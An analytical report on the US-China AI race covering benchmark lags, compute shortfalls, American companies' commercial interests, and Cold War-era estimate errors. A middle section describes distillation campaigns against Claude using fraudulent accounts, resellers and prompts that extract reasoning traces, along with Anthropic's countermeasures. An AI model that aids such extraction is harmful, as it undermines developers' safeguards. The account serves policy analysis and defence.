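Developers know which public benchmarks journalists and customers look at, and they can train for them. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public ones and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Training for the public benchmarks would produce this pattern, which also matches CAISI's results for DeepSeek. But the two groups of tests may also cover different skills, so such training may not explain all of the roughly four-month difference.

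Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, thinks closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. He also says open-model companies are technically very strong at keeping up on established benchmarks, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models mid 2026*. Both could be true if Chinese companies focus on the tests the market judges them by, which might be a sensible choice for a company with little compute.

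The age of a test also matters. Once the best models all score above 90%, the test can no longer separate them, and a new, harder one may reveal a gap that already existed. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore compares models within eras, setting the best result of each era at 100. In the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched it seven months later, in December, with 94.1 against 95.5. Epoch's average lag, calculated by a quite different method, is also seven months.

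Most rankings ignore price. In the British tests, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a user could run DeepSeek's model 71 times for the price of one run with Claude. The extra runs help only if the cheaper model sometimes succeeds and the user can tell when it has, which is true for many jobs. A company sorting customer complaints would not need a model that is half a year ahead.

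A low list price can mislead in the other direction. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per word as Claude Opus 5.5, but it writes a lot. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model produced 150 million tokens (pieces of words) to complete the index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. A model that has to think at much greater length than another to reach the same high score is, in one sense, weaker. It also uses more compute, which China has less of than the United States.

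Many of those who publish estimates also have an interest in the answer. CAISI's announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, in September 2025, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted" (CAISI). The agency's duties include advancing American leadership in AI. A reader could fairly suspect it of choosing tests that favor American models.

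The published details mostly count against that suspicion. In 2025 CAISI reported that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In December 2025 it reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8% (CAISI). An agency that wanted only to promote American products could have left out those last two results. The choice of subjects is harder to defend completely, because cybersecurity, where Chinese models are weakest, makes up a fifth of CAISI's overall score. A government has good reason to care about cybersecurity, more than most users do.

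Private testers and commentators need the same scrutiny. Jack Clark, who suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks, co-founded Anthropic. He offered no measurements, though the joint government tests a week after K3's launch were consistent with his suspicion. Alibaba said its own Qwen3.8 Max was second only to Fable 5, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI innovations like Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Max*. Developers everywhere publish the results that suit them, so tests that someone else chose in advance deserve more weight.

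### Fewer chips

The much larger American lead in compute is visible even in a comparison of single data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware. The site has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

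Horinger is held back by its chips rather than by electricity. Each Huawei chip does less work than an Nvidia chip and uses power less efficiently, and Huawei makes fewer of them. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply performance by volume and conclude that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. They think Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, because American export controls limit what it most needs to expand.

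Investment is similarly unbalanced. Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, about 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into Chinese AI, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web. The Index warns that this probably understates Chinese spending because it leaves out state investment funds.

If compute translated directly into capability, Chinese models should be falling further behind every year. Lambert finds it surprising that they were not, at least up to mid-2026. One reason is that reproducing an advance is easier than making it first. Another is that Chinese companies still use American hardware, much of it rented abroad. In October, the Russian site ServerNews (2026), in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, relayed a South China Morning Post report that put China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million Nvidia H100 chips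 in 2026, with a forecast of 2.8 million for the end of 2027.

The Commerce Department's restriction on such rentals took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule puts the October forecast in doubt, though how much access it removes will depend on which licences Washington grants and how well it can identify the real customers.

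Commentators expect the lag to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a figure of up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*, expects the American lead, now three to six months, to reach nine months as curbs on rented chips, smuggled chips and distillation take effect together. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all foreign compute.

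Slower releases alone could produce roughly that lag. If a company is again three months behind on the day of each release, its average lag is six months when it releases every six months and nine months when it releases every twelve. This assumes its new models are still only three months behind when they appear, which would be hard with less compute. But the national lag would grow by less than Moonshot's own if Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu released their models at different times, or if one of them had enough chips at home. The effect will also take a while to show, because companies can still release models they trained before the rule.

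Until that happens, nobody can tell how much of China's present position depends on American inputs. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that this matters more than the lag to anyone who wants American companies to slow down for safety. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. If the homegrown part is large, Chinese companies would keep improving during an American slowdown and could catch up within the eight or nine months that scaling01's forward-looking estimate implies. If much of their progress is derived from American models, it would slow down too.

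## How do American commercial interests shape the picture of the race?

Much of the evidence that Chinese models owe their progress to American ones comes from the American companies that compete with them. These companies also sell AI to the Pentagon, and they cite China when they ask the US government for lighter rules or tighter export controls. Their claims may still be true, but they need as much scrutiny as Alibaba's denials.

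### The laboratories and the Pentagon

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national security. This is deeper military involvement than the public record shows for DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba, since nobody has published a contract commissioning any of them to build something for the PLA.

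The contracts did not settle who decides how the military may use a model. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave the company a deadline to agree, threatening to compel it under the Defense Production Act or to label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused. On 27 February Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work, which it said contained similar limits.

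Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a judge in San Francisco blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version of the label, issued under a different law, while it considered the case.

The American government, like the Chinese one, had tried to punish a company for displeasing it. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could refuse openly, explain why and go to court, whereas Manus had no court to appeal to and two of its founders could not leave China. Anthropic's weakness was commercial, because the Pentagon had another supplier the same evening, much as the PLA can turn to the next bidder.

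A presidential memorandum of June 2026 leaves little room for AI suppliers to set terms of use. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes a chain of command from the public through the president to the soldier, with commanders and agency heads accountable for how they use AI.

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In a joint statement on 5 December they announced no pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to their models. China's National Intelligence Law would oblige a Chinese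 company to keep such a request secret. This comparison makes the United States look slightly more open than it is, because outsiders learned of the NSA's request from a newspaper, and requests that companies quietly grant may leave no public trace in either country.

### Who gains from which assessment

American companies and officials have drawn opposite lessons from the same Chinese releases. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said it proved Trump right to revoke Joe Biden's order on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Amodei argued the same month that R1 made export controls more important. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Sacks again used a Chinese model to argue against regulation and accused companies of seeking "regulatory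 capture", meaning rules that suit the companies being regulated. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in response to the same model that America should embrace Chinese AI.

| Who | Picture of China | What they want | What they gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Determined to overtake America by 2030 | Freedom to train on copyrighted work, faster data-centre construction, more government use of AI | Lower costs and more customers |
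| Anthropic | Close behind, partly through American chips and copied models | Tighter export controls and action against distillation | Weaker competitors |
| Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Ready to pull ahead if America regulates | Fewer state laws on AI | Fewer obligations for their own companies |
| Nvidia | Able to build its own chips if America cuts it off | Permission to sell there | Sales |
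| Palantir and Scale AI, both defence contractors | A military rival that may outspend America | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | Contracts |

In its submission to the White House on 13 March 2025, OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document and found that OpenAI invoked the country in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Google, in its submission the same day, wrote more neutrally of a "global AI competition" that policy would decide.

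The copyright argument has some merit, because American companies would be at a disadvantage if only they had to pay for books, but the disadvantage may be small. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over its use of pirated books. That is about 0.2% of what the biggest American technology companies will spend on computing clusters in 2026. Licensing everything a model learns from would cost more than this settlement, but probably not enough to decide the race.

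Executives have made similar arguments in testimony. In April 2018, when senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's misuse of personal data, he warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful models. Two years later, at a hearing on winning the AI race, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry, and participants portrayed some alternatives to the industry's preferred rules as anti-American.

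The argument also appears in state politics. In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that a bill to require safety tests of powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 the firm and Greg Brockman of OpenAI launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies they say would help China.

Military suppliers have an even more direct interest. In 2023 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale had won a $249 million contract the year before, so this testimony did not win it. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the use of drones in Ukraine had given it other reasons to buy AI.

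Investors can profit as well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power supply. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in chip, data centre and energy companies. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

### Chip sales and the government's share

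Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China, 13% of its revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. In November 2025, with Nvidia's best chips still barred from the country, Huang told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race. Within hours he softened this, saying that China was "nanoseconds behind".

Nvidia and Sacks argue that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, whereas a ban gives Huawei a captive market. Anthropic and other supporters of controls reply that China is short of chips, so each one Nvidia sells there adds to what Chinese companies can train. Their argument is stronger for the next few years, because Huawei cannot yet make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia's. Nvidia's argument is about the longer term, but it holds only if Beijing lets Chinese companies stay dependent, and in 2025 Chinese regulators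 were already telling them to cancel Nvidia orders.

The US government has a financial interest in these sales too. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 there if the government received 25%. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. On sales of $10 billion the government would collect $2.5 billion, about 0.05% of federal revenue. That is too little to drive policy by itself, but it lets a president describe a security concession as a good deal.

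The US government has owned about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, which has many customers in China, since August 2025. It also holds a golden share in the steelmaker US Steel, which lets it veto decisions such as closing plants. State shareholding therefore no longer clearly distinguishes Chinese companies from American ones.

### From broken terms of service to a security threat

OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating distillation soon after DeepSeek released R1. On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House committee on competition with China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed.

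Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleged that three Chinese companies had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. DeepSeek, the company that has alarmed Washington most, accounted for about 150,000, or less than 1%.

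Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the companies' queries with other customers' queries. DeepSeek used some prompts to have Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a developer worked examples to train on. It used others to have Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could guide the training of another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

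Anthropic said it had identified the companies from internet addresses, from account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and from what other firms had seen. It did not publish the records. The charge is still easier to believe than those in the White House memo on Alibaba, because it is more detailed and other evidence fits it. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its own model, and in September China's internet regulator was reportedly examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Claude.

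The companies had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on Chinese customers. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard practice begins, since developers everywhere distil models, usually their own. Anthropic called the matter a threat to national security for two reasons. It said copied models would probably lack safeguards against misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and Chinese developers could pass them to the armed forces. It also said distillation undermines export controls, because progress that depends on copying looks like proof that the controls have failed.

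The argument about export controls is sound if copying brings large gains. The argument about safeguards is weaker, because users can remove safeguards from any open-weight model, whether or not its abilities were copied. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's filters explain Kimi K3's poor results on cyberattacks. If so, the abilities that worry governments most are among the hardest to copy.

The government adopted the companies' complaint on 23 April, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing entities based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) described the memo as the first major American response to Silicon Valley's complaints. According to ASIS International, Kratsios gave both commercial and security reasons, warning that cheap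 copies could undermine the American market and that those copying the models could strip out security protocols. He promised to share intelligence with the companies but imposed no sanctions. A day earlier, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a House committee had approved a bill to list offenders publicly and authorise sanctions.

Anthropic made its largest accusation in a 10 June letter to two senators. According to a report carried by Euronext, the company said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might need, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to detect.

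Anthropic was then reportedly preparing to go public. Osmonbekov (2026) noted that existing export controls do not cover distillation, and connected the dispute to whether the company could defend its lead. An accusation of copying suits a company in that position, because a competitor that had to copy Claude makes Claude look worth paying for and protecting, while one that had caught up through its own research would make it look replaceable. This motive is a reason to want the records, but it does not make the numbers false.

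### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build it. He wrote on X that Moonshot had developed an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection, CyberScoop reported. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*, he also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's export-controlled GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models".

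Anthropic had released Fable 5 only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, which limits how much Fable could have contributed to it. Moonshot probably had enough time to improve a nearly finished model with Fable's answers, but not to build one of K3's size from scratch. It could have used earlier Claude models for longer, as Anthropic had alleged in February. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, gave most of the credit to the talent, infrastructure and resources behind K3. But she also compared distillation to teaching students to pass tests without understanding the subject.

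Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. That same week, the administration defended open-weight models and "legitimate" distillation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026), both of which many American companies depend on.

Beijing replied on 27 July. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) called the accusations baseless and a double standard. It said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, but named none. It also cited the short interval between American and Chinese releases as evidence of Chinese ability, but copying would shorten that interval too. Its best point was that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. Their request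 shows how useful the models are, but it is not evidence of how Moonshot made them.

By mid-October Washington had not put any Chinese developer on its main trade blacklist over distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures. A Senate defence bill would stop the Pentagon using models from at least ten Chinese companies, or models substantially derived from them. A House bill would apply a similar ban to the whole federal government.

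Anthropic's own technical changes may have had more effect. It stopped users from rewriting earlier parts of a conversation to draw out Claude's reasoning, banned tens of thousands of accounts and began charging for some malicious requests. Anthropic says these steps cut the reasoning others could extract by 90% to 99% and cost it some revenue.

In late November Zhipu was behind schedule with its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. A person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the best sign so far that the American complaint had substance, because it concerns a Chinese company's schedule and does not come from an American competitor. But it rests on one unnamed source, and large models are often late for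 ordinary reasons. Future delays will be harder to attribute, because the restriction on renting American compute abroad took effect only weeks after Anthropic's changes.

### Did American companies invent the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that the story of a race to AGI between the United States and China comes almost entirely from people and organisations linked to the United States. He set out much of the case in The Wire China with Kristy Loke, an independent researcher. They argue that China's leaders have not made AGI a national priority, so at most one of the two countries is racing. They say that those who claim China is racing are largely American executives and policy experts, and that the companies use the claim to seek energy, data and freedom from regulation. They conclude that the race to AGI is between American companies.

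He calls it plausible that AI could reach a point where the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely, in a paper quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025). But he objects to the claim that China is already pursuing such an advantage.

Transformer's article, written by one of his co-authors, supplies much of the evidence about who promoted the story. In 2017 Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later decided that the warning was a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. The commission was chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and was full of industry insiders.

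The argument goes too far if it means that Americans made the story up. By Transformer's own account, American alarm began in 2017 with a real Chinese plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Some of the people behind the 2022 chip controls came from research centres supported by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, and had no AI products to sell. The foundation had ties to the industry, though, having earlier granted OpenAI $30 million and having close links with Anthropic. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses, so the critics are not complete outsiders either.

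A company with a commercial interest in the AI race can still be right about it. Nvidia would profit if Chinese developers kept using its chips, but that might also be good for American security. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which suggests that it believes its own warnings, though they could still be wrong.

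A better test is whether a claim holds up when people with different interests examine it. British government testers, who have no model to sell, confirm that Chinese models are months rather than years behind. The distillation charge has some support from outside the companies that made it, but no one has independently measured how much the copying helped. The claim that Beijing is racing to AGI holds up worst, because it depends mostly on reading ambition into cautious official phrases.

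Ó hÉigeartaigh worries most that the story of a race could become self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks of New America, an American think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, whose opening line describes a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. That is one person's impression, and Chinese leaders have since spoken more openly about the danger of losing control of AI.

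## Were American estimates of earlier rivals early or overstated?

Americans have often had to guess how close a rival was to an important technology. Historians can now check several of those guesses, and have found that Americans overestimated the rival's progress in some cases and underestimated it in others.

### How to judge an old assessment

Judging an estimate fairly means comparing its exact claim, date and stated confidence with later evidence, ideally the rival's own records or a physical count. An estimate was right if the outcome fell within its stated range, and early if what it described came true later than predicted. It was overstated if the rival had less than estimated at the time, or has never achieved what was described. It was understated if the rival had more than estimated, or got there sooner.

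One document can receive several of these marks, because it may contain separate claims about what the rival has, what it will have and what it wants. Forecasts of what a rival *could* build also need to be judged separately from forecasts of what it *would* build. An analyst who wrote that a factory could make 500 aircraft may have been right about its capacity even if it made only 90. A conditional warning, such as one that a rival will pull ahead unless Washington acts, remains untested if Washington does act.

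### The supposed German lead

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning Franklin Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission only eight months earlier. But nobody made a proper estimate of Germany's progress. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told Roosevelt that the two countries might be in a race. He added that he knew nothing about the state of the German programme and had taken no steps to find out.

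Three months later Germany decided against a full-scale attempt. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield 2022) gives three reasons. The physicists and the armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other arms production needed the raw materials and workers. And Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, could not rule out that a fission explosion would ignite the atmosphere. When the Americans captured Heisenberg, his group had not yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which scientists in Chicago had managed in December 1942. That makes it hard to believe the passing remark in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) that he was on the verge of building a bomb.

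From mid-1942 at the latest, Americans overestimated how close the race with Germany for an atomic bomb was, because they lacked information about the German program. An American intelligence team corrected the estimate in November 1944, when it found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. By then the American project was going ahead regardless of the German threat. Joseph Rotblat, who learned that autumn that there was no German bomb to deter, was the only scientist to resign for that reason.

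### The Soviet bomb

The next estimate erred in the other direction. In July 1948 the CIA sent Harry Truman its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which called a Soviet bomb by mid-1950 "remotely possible" and gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949.

The estimate understated Soviet progress. Its most probable date was almost four years too late, and even its earliest date was about ten months too late. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months", according to Burr (2009). That defence works only if the error is measured from the earliest date instead of the most probable one. Other predictions had been further off. According to War on the Rocks, Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and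 Truman had thought they would never succeed.

More analysis had made the CIA's forecast worse. In October 1946, with very little evidence, its analysts expected a Soviet bomb "at some time between 1950 and 1953". Over the next two years they moved towards the end of that range, mainly because they thought the Soviets were short of uranium. The United States and Britain had bought up the known sources of high-grade ore outside the Soviet Union, and the West restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviets had little ore of their own, but they were already mining much poorer, usable deposits in the Urals.

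The analysts had evidence of this but discounted it. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States produced only three to five tons of calcium a year. The only plausible use for so much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make about 60 tons of it a month. The analysts calculated that this would supply two large reactors, but concluded that the Soviets could not be running them because they did not have the ore.

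American analysts also used their country's wartime progress as a timetable for the Soviet bomb. As Steury points out, this ignored how much easier it is to build something that others have already shown to work. The analysts also did not know how thoroughly Soviet spies had penetrated the American project. Burr says this spying saved the Soviets a year or two. Anyone who assumes that controls on a scarce input will hold a rival back can make the same mistakes.

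On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test on its filters. It was the detection system's 112th alert, and the first 111 had all had natural causes. While scientists were confirming the result, CIA analysts who had not heard of it produced another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

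### The bomber gap

In July 1955 American attachés at an air show in Moscow counted 28 Bisons, a new heavy bomber that seemed able to reach the United States. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA volume, the journalist Fred Kaplan describes how Air Force intelligence interpreted that count. The analysts assumed that the Soviets had built about twice as many Bisons as they had shown. To project production, they worked out the factory's floor space from captured German photographs, assumed two shifts and rising efficiency, and added a second factory that did not yet exist. They also assumed that the Soviets wanted enough bombers to destroy a long list of American targets, which would take about 500. The official estimate of 1956 forecast 500 within four or five years.

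According to Belfield, the Soviet Union built only 93 Bisons. Even including its other intercontinental bomber, the Bear, it had no more than about 200 such aircraft in the following decade. The forecast was overstated, mainly because analysts assumed the Soviet government intended to build as many bombers as a factory could make.

The error persisted partly because it served the Air Force's interests. A large Soviet bomber fleet justified a large American one, and with it a bigger share of the defence budget. The Army, which competed for the same money, sided with the sceptics. Soviet showmanship may also have contributed. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* notes that people later blamed the scare on a deception at the air show, and some analysts suspected that the same planes had flown past twice. Kaplan says nobody has confirmed that.

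CIA economists who normally studied Soviet industry found the Air Force's mistake by reading the numbers on the Bison bombers' tails. They saw numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building Bisons in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force believed. Photographs taken by American U-2 spy planes in July 1956 also showed no Bisons at nine bomber bases, although the Air Force had claimed there were almost 100, according to a history of the flights carried by the Cande Museum.

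### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. Kaplan argues that the Air Force took the figure of 500 from its bomber forecast and applied it to missiles.

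The agencies later lowered their forecasts, though not nearly enough. The estimate they approved in February 1960 can be compared year by year with the number of launchers that the CIA later established:

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

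The analysts' main mistake was to assume that the Soviets would deploy the missile they were testing. It was powerful but huge, and its fuel could not stay in the tank for long. Soviet leaders apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy very few and wait for a smaller model. In the West, continued tests of the old missile looked like preparation for mass deployment. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked at the time why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

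That article also blames a false comparison. Critics of the Eisenhower administration compared the number of missiles that American intelligence projected the Soviets could deploy with the number the United States planned to deploy. The Air Force, which was again defending its budget, and John F. Kennedy, who was running for election, both stood to benefit from the comparison.

Missing data made the argument over Soviet missile numbers almost impossible to settle. By spring 1960 analysts had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and confirmed only the test range. CIA officers calculated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to half a million construction workers, who would be hard to hide. The Air Force correctly replied that the U-2 had not photographed large parts of the country. Although one photograph could have proved that a missile site existed, analysts would have needed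 photographs of almost the whole country to prove that there were hardly any.

Satellites made it possible to correct the American overestimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The June 1961 estimate still put the number of launchers at 50 to 100. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has since published, cut the figure to between 10 and 25 that September. It also forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual number was 91. The Air Force dissented and expected about 250.

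American estimates from 1957 to 1961 badly overstated Soviet missile strength at the time. The United States had about forty operational missiles in 1961, and the missile gap was in its favour. The forecast of 500 Soviet missiles, however, was early. The Soviet Union passed that total in about 1967 and by 1970 had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, American analysts underestimated the number of Soviet launchers in the 1960s by about as much as they had previously overestimated it. The percentage error was much smaller because the force had grown so large. The analysts had not realised how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States.

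### Team B

That record of underestimates became a political argument. Wohlstetter (1974), an influential nuclear strategist, attacked the "myth of invariable overestimation", pointing out that the United States had underestimated Soviet deployments for far longer than the missile gap had lasted. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed panels of outsiders to draw their own conclusions from the agency's intelligence. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes chaired the best-known panel, Team B. It concluded that CIA analysts focused on counting weapons, paid too little attention to Soviet aims and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. The panel believed Moscow wanted superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

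The panel's claims about weapons were overstated. It expected the Soviets to have about 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984. The historian Anne Hessing Cahn, who published an account of the exercise in 1993, puts the actual number at 235. The panel also found no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without listening for them, but it suggested that they might already have secretly deployed a way to do so, a claim that no observation could have disproved.

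Team B's judgement of Soviet aims is harder to assess. Soviet planners prepared seriously to fight a nuclear war, but former Soviet officials interviewed after the Cold War said their leaders dreaded one, which suggests that Team B overstated Moscow's willingness to risk it. The organisers had chosen members who already took a pessimistic view of Soviet intentions, and the panel interpreted the evidence about weapons accordingly.

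The CIA's *Watching the Bear* finds that American assessments, including the agency's own, hardly ever considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a reaction to American ones. Some of the agency's estimates from these years were also too high. In 1983 it concluded that Soviet spending on weapons had in fact barely grown since the mid-1970s, and an internal review in 1989 found that it had repeatedly overestimated how fast the Soviets would modernise their nuclear forces.

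### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 the rival Americans feared in AI was Japan, an ally. That year Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project with eight electronics companies, including Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could reason, understand speech and translate between languages.

Americans were alarmed that a Japanese ministry was directing commercial companies. In the late 1970s MITI had organised joint research on chips, and Japanese companies had then taken much of the memory chip market from American ones. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan might come to dominate all of computing, and called for a national response. Feigenbaum was a leading expert in the field, but he had also co-founded companies that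 sold the kind of AI software he wanted America to invest in.

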